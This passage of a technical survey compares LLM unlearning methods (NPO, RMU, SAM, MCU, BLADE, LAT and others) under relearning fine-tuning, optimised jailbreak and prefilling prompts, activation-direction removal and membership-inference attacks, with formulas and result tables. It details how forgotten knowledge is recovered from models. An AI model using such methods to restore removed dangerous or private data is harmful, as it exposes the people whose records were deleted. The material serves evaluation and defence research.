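$$\min_\theta\; L_f(\theta)+\alpha L_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell\in P}L_{probe}^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi^*)$$

$L_f$ is the NPO loss, $L_r$ is the loss on retained data, $P$ is a set of four layers and $\phi^*$ is the best probes for the current weights. The probes learn to extract the forgotten text, while the model learns to maximize their loss. Training against the probes adds about two hours to a run that otherwise takes one or two.

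The next table shows results for the news articles, before and after 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set. SAM is a version of NPO meant to keep small changes to the weights from undoing the forgetting.

| Method | Verbatim recall, before and after relearning | Knowledge of forgotten articles, before and after relearning | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
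| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS is clearly better than SAM at keeping the original wording from returning, with about the same loss of retained knowledge. The paper claims reductions of 61% and 19% relative to SAM after relearning, but its own results show 35% and 10%. The test also includes the texts used for relearning, so some of the recall may be new memorisation.

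The gains are smaller on TOFU. After unlearning with PARS, 13.0% of the model's answers still implied the correct one, though Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the forgetting as perfect. The figure was 26.7% for the original model and 18.6% for NPO. After relearning, PARS and NPO tied at 20.4%. Over 64 sampled answers, leakage was 73.7% for PARS and 75.9% for NPO.

The membership inference result is more worrying. A test related to Min-K% Prob gave the forgotten texts an average score of −1.8 in the original model, between −3 and −7 after the other methods, and −104.6 after PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting, but a score this low is extreme over-unlearning unless texts that weren't in the training data score almost as low. If they don't, the insurer could identify Vogt's letter by the unusually low probability the model assigns to it.

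### Which directions unlearning moves

Probes show that information remains, but they don't explain why fine-tuning brings it back so quickly. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for an explanation in the geometry of the activations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation across the forget set, with the rest spread over thousands of minor directions.

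For each direction $v_k$, they measured how much of the movement caused by unlearning was undone by relearning:

$$\text{recovery}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

where $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models. If the position along a direction goes from 8 to −2 in unlearning and back to 7 in relearning, the recovery is 90%.

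Gradient ascent moved the activations mostly along the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed a much smaller share of the movement along the minor directions. The pattern was the same for NPO and RMU, for training with LoRA, and for forget sets of different sizes. However, the share is less reliable for minor directions, because unlearning hardly moves the activations along them and calculating it means dividing by a number close to zero.

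### A two-dimensional example

To explain the pattern, Xiao and colleagues approximate the network as linear near its original weights. In this approximation, each relearning step closes a fraction of the remaining gap along a direction, and the fraction is proportional to the variance $\sigma_k^2$ of the activations in that direction. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T}$$

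where $c$ depends on the training settings. The same approximation implies that unlearning moves the activations along each direction by an amount roughly proportional to $\sigma_k$.

Suppose the clinic's letters vary in only two directions. The first, with variance 100, reflects features that many letters share. The second, with variance 1, reflects details specific to one letter. Let $c$ be 0.001 and the number of relearning steps be 30.

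| | Shared direction | Letter-specific direction |
|---|---|---|
| Movement caused by unlearning | 10 | 1 |
| Share reversed by relearning | 95% | 3% |
| Movement left | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Thirty steps of relearning reduce the total distance from the original activations from 10.05 to 1.09, undoing almost nine tenths of the unlearning. If unlearning had instead moved the activations by 10.05 along the letter-specific direction alone, a distance of 9.75 would remain after the same 30 steps, which is the reason for the defence.

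The example also shows a gap in the argument. Unlearning moved the activations by one standard deviation along both directions, and after relearning they are still almost one standard deviation from their original value along the letter-specific direction. If Vogt's treatment date depended mainly on that direction, the date wouldn't come back. The formula therefore explains the return of forgotten answers only if the model relies mostly on the shared directions to produce them. This seems plausible, since Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppresses standard phrases more than names, but the geometry alone doesn't prove it.

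Under the formula, reversibility also depends on how long the attacker trains. With 3,000 steps instead of 30, relearning would reverse 95% of the movement in the letter-specific direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice, because different letters move the model differently along minor directions and their effects cancel out. If so, an attacker who has only related letters might be unable to reverse the forgetting, while one who has Vogt's own might still be able to. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) is about reversibility in language models.

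### A defence in the minor directions

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant part of the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. It replaces $h$ with

$$P_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k$$

where $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and the other $v_k$ are the strongest principal components. RMU, for example, then pushes only what is left towards its random vector.

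Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's attack, which fine-tunes the model on four fifths of the forgotten facts and tests it on the remaining fifth. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains part of each layer to produce outputs at right angles to the original ones. They also added MCU to Sondej and Yang's CIR, which filters shared directions out of each weight update. The figures are the average probability given to the correct answer after the attack, and guessing would give about 25%.

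| Method | Computer security | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Adding MCU alone barely helps RMU on the two WMDP subjects. CIR provides most of the protection in the strongest combination, though MCU reduces recovery further. General knowledge hardly declines, with an MMLU score of about 64 to 65, compared with 65.1 for the original model.

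The best evidence for the geometric explanation comes from a control in which Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of directions but chose them differently. On computer security, accuracy after the attack was 37.6% when they removed random directions, about the same as without MCU, and 36.9% when they removed directions from the middle of the ranking. Removing the dominant directions lowered it to 31.6%. The advantage remained when they compared models that had forgotten equally well before the attack.

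The method is sensitive to details, however. On biology, removing only two directions raised post-attack accuracy to 36.7%, which is worse than not using MCU. Leaving out the average activation had a similar effect. MCU is also not always the best addition to CIR. SAM did better with MLP Breaking on computer security, where it lowered post-attack accuracy to 28.5%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that fine-tunes the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on part of the forget set. This fully restored a model unlearned by gradient ascent, to 58.6% on computer security, while the strongest MCU combination stayed at 28.7%. A real attacker with the original model could ask it the questions directly, but the test shows that MCU resists more than one kind of fine-tuning.

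### Far from the original and still recoverable

A large change in the activations doesn't mean the information is gone. *Beyond Forgetting* studies a method related to RMU that adds a fixed vector to the activations of forgotten texts. With a random vector, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations was 0.11, so they were almost at right angles.

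This looks like almost complete replacement, but the training target is the original activation plus a constant:

$$h_{target}=h_{original}+c\,u$$

If $u$ is at right angles to the original activation, adding a vector $c\,u$ nine times as long is enough to give a similarity of 0.11. Anyone who knew $c\,u$ could subtract it and recover the original. Training won't reach this target exactly, and later layers may have difficulty using the original signal when the added one is nine times as large, but the objective doesn't require the model to erase the information.

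When the researchers drew a new random vector at every step, the pushes largely cancelled out, so the similarity stayed at 0.98 and accuracy at 53.1%. To unlearn successfully, the method must therefore push consistently in one direction, which may also make the change easier to undo. *Beyond Forgetting* acknowledges that the method may only mask knowledge, and that relearning and targeted attacks can bring it back.

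### From a trace to usable knowledge

A probe may be able to tell from an unlearned model's hidden states whether a prompt concerns a hepatitis patient, but it would probably succeed on a retrained model too, because the prompt and general medical knowledge are enough to identify the topic. To show that the unlearned model retains Vogt's treatment date, the probe has to pick March 2019 over other months that fit her letter equally well, and do so more accurately than the same probe does on a retrained model.

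A probe can also learn the answers during its own training. In Llama-2-7B, an output matrix has about 131 million weights, easily enough to memorise a few hundred answers. Testing on held-out questions prevents a probe from repeating those answers, but not from inferring one fact from another. If questions about the same invented author appear in both the training and the test set, the probe may learn the author's genre from one and use it in the other. Using independent facts, as Deeb and Roger do, would avoid this. Researchers could also train the probe on randomly reassigned dates. If it then predicts the false dates of patients it has never seen, the questions themselves must contain clues to those dates.

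Even a genuine trace may not affect the model's answers. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, they would copy the original model's hidden state for a question about Vogt into one layer of the unlearned model. If the unlearned model then gives the right date, its later layers can still use the information, and unlearning must have blocked it earlier. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses this technique to study how deep unlearning goes. A patch near the last layer proves little, however, because the copied state may already contain the finished answer.

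Recovering knowledge by removing something from the unlearned model is stronger evidence than training a probe, because the removal adds no information about the particular question. Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model's full accuracy on questions about dangerous biology by removing one direction from its activations at each layer. No probe had to learn the answers, so the knowledge was still in the weights and the model could use it.

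Such interventions need a comparison with random directions, because any large change may alter a model's behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* trained a probe to find a direction associated with refusing requests and used it as the target for unlearning. This raised a Llama-3 model's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 3.8% to 100%, while a random vector raised it only to 4.8%. A probe's accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. In the same study, a truthfulness probe that was right only 56% of the time still found a direction that made a model's answers match truthful ones more closely.

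## Whether resistance to one attack predicts resistance to the others

A developer who can run only one test would like its result to predict resistance to the other attacks. In a few studies that ran several attacks on the same unlearned models, methods that resisted adversarial prompts mostly resisted relearning as well. But the models least likely to reveal forgotten answers were often the ones whose deletions were easiest to detect with membership inference.

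### Adversarial prompts and changes to the weights

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP's biology questions. They attacked each model in four ways: fine-tuning it on samples from the forget set, which they call in-domain relearning; fine-tuning it on unrelated tasks such as mathematics word problems; storing its weights at four bits; and using the optimised prompts that Łucki and colleagues developed.

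Fine-tuning on the forget set recovered more forgotten knowledge than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Some of this apparent recovery may be new learning, since the samples cover the forgotten subject. The comparison between methods is fair, though, because every model received the same treatment. The table shows how the three families of methods performed without any added defence.

| Family | How it forgets | Relearning and adversarial prompts | Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks |
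|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven (gradient difference, NPO) | Pushes the output probabilities away from the original model's | Generally the most resistant | NPO less resistant than RMU on multiple choice |
| Representation misalignment (RMU) | Disrupts the activations | Generally less resistant | RMU more resistant than NPO on multiple choice |
| Rejection-based (DPO, ELM) | Trains the model to refuse or to answer like a novice | Mixed, with ELM hardly resisting prompts at all | DPO the most resistant of this family |

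A company that tested its model only by fine-tuning it for ordinary use might choose RMU over NPO, even though RMU holds up worse against a deliberate attacker.

Across the twelve models, resistance to optimised prompts correlated more strongly with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that relearning and optimised prompts both use forget data to search for the worst case, while fine-tuning on mathematics disturbs the model without targeting the forgotten subject.

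The earlier results from Łucki and colleagues fit this, since RMU, refusal training and NPO ranked in the same order against their optimised text as against fine-tuning on five texts. The ranking was different when they read answers from the intermediate layers, so resistance to an attack that only reads the activations may not predict resistance to one that searches for a way to restore the answers.

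The link between resistance to adversarial prompts and resistance to relearning is also weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the twelve methods are variants of NPO or RMU, so a few underlying differences could account for most of the pattern. Damage to the models could also produce it. Fan and colleagues suggest that models unlearned with NPO and related methods resist adversarial prompts partly because they have lost some of their ability to write. A model that can't write a sensible answer about biology may resist every attack without having forgotten anything.

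Damage from quantization can easily be mistaken for resistance to it. When Fan and colleagues stored the weights at four bits, models from the RMU and refusal families scored lower on the dangerous questions, as if they had forgotten more, but their general knowledge fell much further. Divergence-driven methods hardly changed. Fan and colleagues also found that removing knowledge of a subject generally survived quantization better than removing particular texts, so quantization may threaten Hanne Vogt's deletion request more than the removal of dangerous biology.

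### Defences that carry over

Some unlearning methods, such as NPO with SAM, include a defence against later changes to the weights. TAR, for example, trains an RMU-like model against simulated tampering. Fan and colleagues found that most such defences also helped against attacks they weren't designed for, including adversarial prompts. The exception was latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations during unlearning and gave no consistent improvement when added to RMU.

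However, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that even defences designed to make a model robust to tampering "can be easily undone". This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding, because a defended model may reveal less than an undefended one after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, but an attacker can train for longer or try other settings. Developers can use Fan and colleagues' result to choose between methods, but Che and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on such a defence when releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

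Che and colleagues also recommend tampering attacks as a way to assess risks before deployment. This makes sense even for a company that never intends to release its weights. It can't try every prompt its users might write, but it can fine-tune its own model, and if knowledge returns this way, some untried prompt might also reach it. Che and colleagues released 64 models to help explain why some methods suppress a capability more robustly than others. Fan and colleagues object that Che and colleagues measure success only by multiple-choice accuracy.

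### What free answers change

The test format can change which method looks best. In addition to multiple-choice questions, Fan and colleagues had the models answer in their own words and measured whether each answer implied what the original model would have said. An NPO model and an RMU model with the same multiple-choice accuracy could differ significantly on the open-ended test.

The test format also affects how much general ability a model appears to lose through unlearning. NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on following instructions and solving mathematics problems, where the model has to write. TAR resisted tampering better than plain RMU but lost much more of this writing-based ability, and multiple choice would have understated that loss. DPO's written answers stayed close to the original model's, but its multiple-choice scores showed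 no clear advantage over the divergence-driven methods.

Fan and colleagues averaged results across both formats and weighed forgetting against utility. Representation misalignment generally had the best balance, followed by rejection and then divergence-driven methods, even though divergence-driven methods best resisted prompts and relearning.

### Forgetting well and leaking membership

Fan and colleagues' four attacks don't include membership inference. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured both forgetting and membership leakage for eleven methods. On TOFU, their attacker sees only the text of the model's answers. It compares answers about forgotten authors with answers to similar questions about made-up authors absent from the training data, and looks for signs of unlearning such as refusals and repetitive text.

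The next table shows results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had to forget 10% of the authors. The forgetting and retention scores use only the content words in the correct answer that aren't already in the question. The forgetting score is the share of these words that the model left out for authors it had to forget, and the retention score is the share it included for authors it should remember. The paper reports leakage on a scale where 1 means none. The table converts this to the attacker's AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

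| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDU | 100% | 90.1% | 0.79 |
| RMU | 96.9% | 99.3% | 0.76 |
| WGA | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.76 |
| SatImp | 91.9% | 99.1% | 0.70 |
| DPO | 93.1% | 97.9% | 0.65 |
| NPO | 87.2% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference | 96.8% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 89.4% | 59.6% | 0.54 |
| CEU | 91.0% | 11.0% | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 74.5% | 27.8% | 0.52 |
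| UNDIAL | 75.9% | 48.9% | 0.50 or lower |

WGA is gradient ascent with smaller updates for words that are already unlikely. PDU is designed to keep the loss on the retain set under a limit during unlearning. SimNPO is NPO without a reference model. Other recent methods are SatImp, CEU and UNDIAL.

The five methods that forgot well and kept over 90% of the retained content also leaked the most. The other six leaked less, but none kept much more than 60% of it. A likely reason is that odd answers about the forgotten authors are easy to spot when a model answers normally about almost everyone else, but not when it is so damaged that it writes strangely about everyone.

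This pattern has exceptions. In the 3-billion-weight model, gradient difference kept only 24.5% of the retained content and still had the highest AUC, 0.85. PDU leaked the most in the larger model, but its AUC in the smaller one was no better than guessing. A company therefore can't assume that a result from a small model holds for a larger one.

For some methods, leakage grew along with forgetting. When RMU had to remove 1% of the authors from the 8-billion-parameter model, the model left out 60.2% of the content it was meant to forget, and the attack failed. When RMU had to remove 10% of the authors, the model left out 96.9%, and the attack's AUC rose to 0.76. The larger forget set may have contributed to the rise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stronger forgetting.

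The conflict was weaker when Tiwary and colleagues tested RWKU, a benchmark of facts about well-known real people that the model had learned in pretraining. When the 8-billion-weight model had to forget 20 of these people, the attack failed against PDU, RMU and WGA, which had leaked the most on TOFU. NPO and DPO still leaked, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.63. The difference may be partly because RMU and WGA forgot less on this benchmark, leaving out 86.0% and 88.6% of the content, respectively.

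A leakage score of 1 also does not rule out leakage, because the score treats every AUC below 0.5 as no leakage. An attacker can reverse the predictions and turn an AUC of 0.39 into 0.61. Tiwary and colleagues make this point themselves in a separate analysis, where two methods had AUCs of 0.39 and 0.40.

Tiwary and colleagues also compared each answer's probability in the original and the unlearned model. They intend this as a way for a company to show that it had carried out a deletion, but an attacker with both models could make the same comparison. For eight of the eleven methods in the table, it separated forgotten from retained answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999 when they chose the best of four statistics for each method. UNDIAL was one of the eight, so the model that passed the text-only attack failed against someone who had kept the original. They propose a sampler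 that hides the difference from users, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

### One method under all three attacks

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) tests its method against jailbreaks, membership inference and relearning. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only added LoRA adapters. Before each forgetting step, it repairs the model with three training steps on the retain set. If the loss on retained data still rises above a limit, BLADE gives that data more weight in later steps and reduces the weight only slowly.

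For each token of a forgotten answer, the forgetting loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;0.7\log V-H(p)\big)$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The loss falls to zero once uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum, and BLADE then stops pushing on that token. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as a safeguard against forgetting too much.

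BLADE's stopping point still requires much more uncertainty than a retrained model would have. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 70% of the maximum uncertainty is that of a random choice among about 3,800 tokens. A model retrained without an author's biography would be much less uncertain about most words in an answer, because ordinary grammar makes many of them predictable.

After a 1-billion-weight Llama model unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors, it gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.009, compared with 0.116 for the retrained model. Utility was almost identical, at 0.593 and 0.591. The table shows how this model and others did against two jailbreak prompts, one of which tells the model to begin by saying that it knows the answer. An attack counts as successful if the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the correct answer by more than half.

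| Method | Jailbreak success | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2.0% | −58.7 |
| BLADE | 2.6% | 56.5 |
| PDU | 2.6% | 58.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 8.7% | −65.8 |
| RMU | 10.9% | 23.1 |
| Gradient difference | 15.4% | −32.3 |
| SimNPO | 52.6% | −99.3 |

NPO, BLADE and PDU resisted the jailbreaks about equally well, and their PrivLeak scores are about equally far from zero. The NPO model still assigns too high a probability to the forgotten texts, while the other two assign too low a probability. Jailbreaks succeeded much more often against RMU and gradient difference, but the PrivLeak scores of these two methods were closer to zero. SimNPO did badly on both measures because the model had forgotten hardly anything. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also tried optimised suffixes on 25 questions per model, but these succeeded on only one to four questions for each method in the table, too few to rank the methods.

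The BLADE paper interprets the method's positive PrivLeak as the absence of a leak. It acknowledges that a high positive value nominally means over-unlearning, but argues that BLADE's good performance on retained data shows clean forgetting. That performance shows that the model still works, but it doesn't answer the privacy question of whether the forgotten authors look like authors the model never saw. When BLADE had to forget only 1% of the authors, its PrivLeak was 88.4. If the retrained model's AUC was about 0.5, the attack would have ranked a forgotten text as more surprising than an unseen one roughly 94% of the time.

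PDU came closest to the ideal PrivLeak of zero, but by chance. Its score was −39.3 when it had to forget 1% of the authors, 4.9 at 5% and 58.5 at 10%. A developer who tested only the 5% case would have reported almost perfect privacy.

For the relearning test, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the entire forget set for one pass. A combined score for utility and forgetting then fell by an average of 69% for BLADE and 61% for PDU. BLADE's score had averaged about 0.82, so it dropped to roughly 0.25, about what SimNPO scored on the smaller model before any attack. Almost complete suppression therefore gave little protection against this fine-tuning. But we can't tell from this result how much of the drop came from residual traces, because the training data contained the answers and the reported comparison doesn't include a retrained model given the same fine-tuning.

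Anyone who obtains the adapters as separate files has an even easier attack, which is to switch them off. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out that this restores the original model, and they count it as an advantage because a developer can undo a mistake. For Vogt, it would mean the company had deleted nothing. To release such a model, the company would at least have to merge the adapters into the weights and withhold the original model.

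### Why the same loss can hide an answer and expose a deletion

Suppose the insurer asks in which month Vogt began treatment. A retrained model might spread its guesses evenly over 120 months, giving each a probability of 1/120 and a loss of 4.8. The company applies unlearning to her letter until the loss on "March 2019" reaches 9, so its model gives that date about once in 8,100 answers. The date then has a 1.2% chance of appearing at least once in 100 sampled answers, compared with 57% for the retrained model. If extraction is the only test, the unlearned model does better than the retrained one.

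But if the model returns probabilities, the insurer can check the loss on all 120 months. It finds about 4.8 for 119 of them and 9 for March 2019. From this gap, the insurer can tell that someone removed a record about Vogt and which month it was from. Real losses would vary from month to month, so a small gap might go unnoticed, but pushing the loss higher makes the gap easier to notice. A loss of 4.8 would have hidden both the deletion and the date, although a sampling attack would then produce the right month more often.

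For dangerous knowledge, this conflict mostly disappears, because the company doesn't need to hide that it removed the knowledge. The model's loss doesn't predict resistance to relearning in either case, because it measures the model's current outputs, not what the weights still hold.

### How far the evidence reaches

All these results come from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. None of the studies tested a deployed commercial model. A hosted service might hide its probabilities or filter its answers, which would weaken some of the attacks. A much larger model, however, might memorise more.

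The data also limit the comparison. BLADE's attack results all concern facts about invented authors that the models learned through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. WMDP and RWKU test knowledge from pretraining, but Fan and colleagues ran no membership attack on WMDP, and Tiwary and colleagues' comparison on RWKU includes neither jailbreaks nor relearning.

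Of these researchers, only Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same models. They report relearning results for two methods, PDU and their own, with one run per setting. Two separate groups found some evidence for the link between prompts and relearning. The evidence for a conflict between suppression and privacy comes mainly from tests on small models and data about fictional people.

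## Defences built into the unlearning step

During unlearning, a developer can train the model to withstand an anticipated attack. Several defences of this kind make one attack harder but do much less against the other two. PRISM, a method from 2025, comes closest to having been tested against all three. A model unlearned with PRISM takes longer to start reciting forgotten passages again, but a little fine-tuning still restores most of its knowledge of them, and membership inference can still identify the forgotten texts.

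### Making small changes to the weights less harmful

Relearning changes the weights, so a developer can look for weights where small changes undo little of the forgetting. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which researchers first used to help models do better on new data. The objective is

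$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ is the loss on retained data. The change $\delta$ represents the attacker's fine-tuning and has length at most $\rho$. The inner part searches for the change that undoes the most forgetting, and the outer part chooses weights for which even that change undoes little.

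Finding the exact worst change at every training step would take too long. For a small $\delta$, however, the loss is nearly linear:

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta^\top g,\qquad g=\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$$

The product $\delta^\top g$ is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the gradient $g$ and has the full length $\rho$. The worst change is therefore $\rho g/\lVert g\rVert$, and substituting it gives

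$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\lVert g\rVert$$

SAM thus adds a penalty on the length of the gradient. Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1.0, but their gradients have lengths of 5 and 0.5. With $\rho=0.1$, the worst nearby losses are about 1.5 and 1.05. The second set scores better under SAM, and a first small fine-tuning step can undo only a tenth as much of its unlearning. In practice, the algorithm moves the weights uphill by $\rho$, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the weights it started from.

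Fan and colleagues unlearned dangerous biology from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned the model on a few texts from the forget set. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25% and the original model scores about 64%.

| Fine-tuning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 texts, one pass | 61% | 50% |
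| 60 texts, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM clearly slows the attack, but fine-tuning on 60 texts still restored about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Training against random changes instead of the worst one gave less protection, and accuracy reached 59% after 60 texts. SAM also helped when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on news articles, mathematics problems or film reviews, which, unlike the earlier texts, could not have taught the model any biology. It lowered general knowledge only slightly, to 42% on MMLU compared with 44% for NPO alone, although both scores are far below the original model's 58%.

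The derivation covers much smaller changes than a real attack makes. Fan and colleagues set the radius $\rho$ to 0.01. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model with Adam, a standard training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The first step changes each weight by roughly 0.00001, so the model moves a distance of about $0.00001\times\sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.84$, more than 80 times the radius used in SAM's training. Any protection must therefore come from the loss staying smooth well outside that radius, which the experiments suggest but the derivation doesn't guarantee. Increasing the radius isn't an easy fix, because Fan and colleagues found that $\rho=0.1$ interfered with unlearning.

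SAM also helped against the jailbreak used by Łucki and colleagues, which places optimised text before a question. The attack undid much of the forgetting produced by plain NPO, but none of the forgetting produced by NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues found that plain NPO had hardly changed the model's predictions for the first few words of an answer, so a jailbreak that gets the answer started can succeed. Adding SAM changed those early predictions as well.

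Later tests by other groups were less favourable to SAM. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), who introduced PRISM in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned unlearned models on 100 texts from the Harry Potter books. After 100 steps, verbatim recall was 17.4 with SAM and 17.5 for NPO with ordinary training on retained data. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found almost no difference on news articles. Both groups compared SAM with their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully than its developers did.

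SAM does not seem to help against membership inference, since a smooth loss can still be much too high. On the news articles, Yan and colleagues measured a PrivLeak of 109.6 with SAM and 109.5 without it, both of which indicate extreme over-unlearning.

### Moving the weights further away

Another approach is to put more distance between the original and unlearned weights, so that an attacker has to move the weights further to undo the unlearning. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the model resist tampering by regularising the weights, adding a term to the training loss that acts on them directly. In two defences described earlier, Xiao and colleagues instead choose the directions in which unlearning moves the activations, and Yoon and colleagues vary the wording of the forget set.

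How far a model's weights move is, on its own, a poor measure of forgetting. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the developer multiplies the weights leading into such a unit by ten and divides those leading out of it by ten, the weights may end up far from their old values, but the outputs stay exactly the same and nothing has been forgotten. A distance penalty therefore needs to move the weights to values that no longer encode the forget set. Researchers call this kind of rescaling weight teleportation, and *WARP* (2025) uses it as part of a method for making unlearning more resistant to attack.

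*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) pushes a model's weights towards random values by repeatedly blending them with freshly drawn random ones. After enough rounds, the model resembles an untrained network. If each round kept 90% of the current weights, only 12% of each original value would remain after 20 rounds. Koloskova and colleagues' certified method also shrinks the weights and adds noise. Both methods erase knowledge the model should keep, which the developer then has to restore.

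The paper tries to delay relearning for as long as possible. A delay is useful if attackers have little computing power, but, as Deeb and Roger point out, a method can slow fine-tuning without removing any information. An unlearned model can even learn the data more slowly than a model that never saw it. In tests with generators of handwritten digits, Mandal and Gottwald found that every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten digit after fine-tuning than a retrained model did. The result was reversed for celebrity faces, so a developer who had tested only the digits would have wrongly concluded that all these methods resist relearning.

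*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides stronger evidence for its method, JensUn, by testing whether fine-tuning restores facts that the fine-tuning data leaves out. The model was trained to forget facts about five topics, and the attacker then fine-tuned it on two of them. On the other three topics, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Storing the weights at four bits restored nothing. These are good results, but a test that stopped at 200 steps would have made the model look safer than it was.

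None of these defences controls the probability the model gives to an individual record. The weights could be far from the original and the model could still give Hanne Vogt's letter an unusually low or high probability, so a developer would have to test for membership inference separately.

### Training against changes to the activations

A jailbreak works by changing the prompt, which in turn changes the activations inside the model. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the developer skips the prompt and changes the activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the change and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. For a prompt $x$ with a desired answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$, the method first finds

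$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

and then trains the model to minimise $L(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y)$. The first step finds the small change to the activations that best brings out the harmful answer, and the second teaches the model to give the desired answer anyway. One such change can stand in for many different prompts that would have a similar effect. It may also produce activations that no prompt could cause, in which case the model learns to resist an attack that nobody can carry out from outside.

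Sheshadri and colleagues first tested LAT on refusal. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, prefilling attacks, which supply the opening words of the model's answer, succeeded 48.8% of the time. Refusal training lowered this to 13.5%, and adding both LAT and a related defence that perturbs the input embeddings lowered it to 6.8%. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. These models had learned to refuse, so the results don't show whether they had lost any knowledge. In separate experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to gradient ascent, RMU and the Who's Harry Potter method, and report that the models forgot more thoroughly and needed more examples to relearn.

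That benefit did not appear in Yan and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned RMU models with and without LAT on 100 forgotten texts, about a quarter of the forget set.

| | Knowledge of retained texts | PrivLeak | Verbatim recall after unlearning | Verbatim recall after 50 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.4 | −57.1 | 99.7 | – |
| RMU | 14.9 | −2.9 | 0.4 | 91.9 |
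| RMU with LAT | 46.4 | −46.5 | 1.0 | 93.9 |
| NPO with retain training | 30.3 | −31.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

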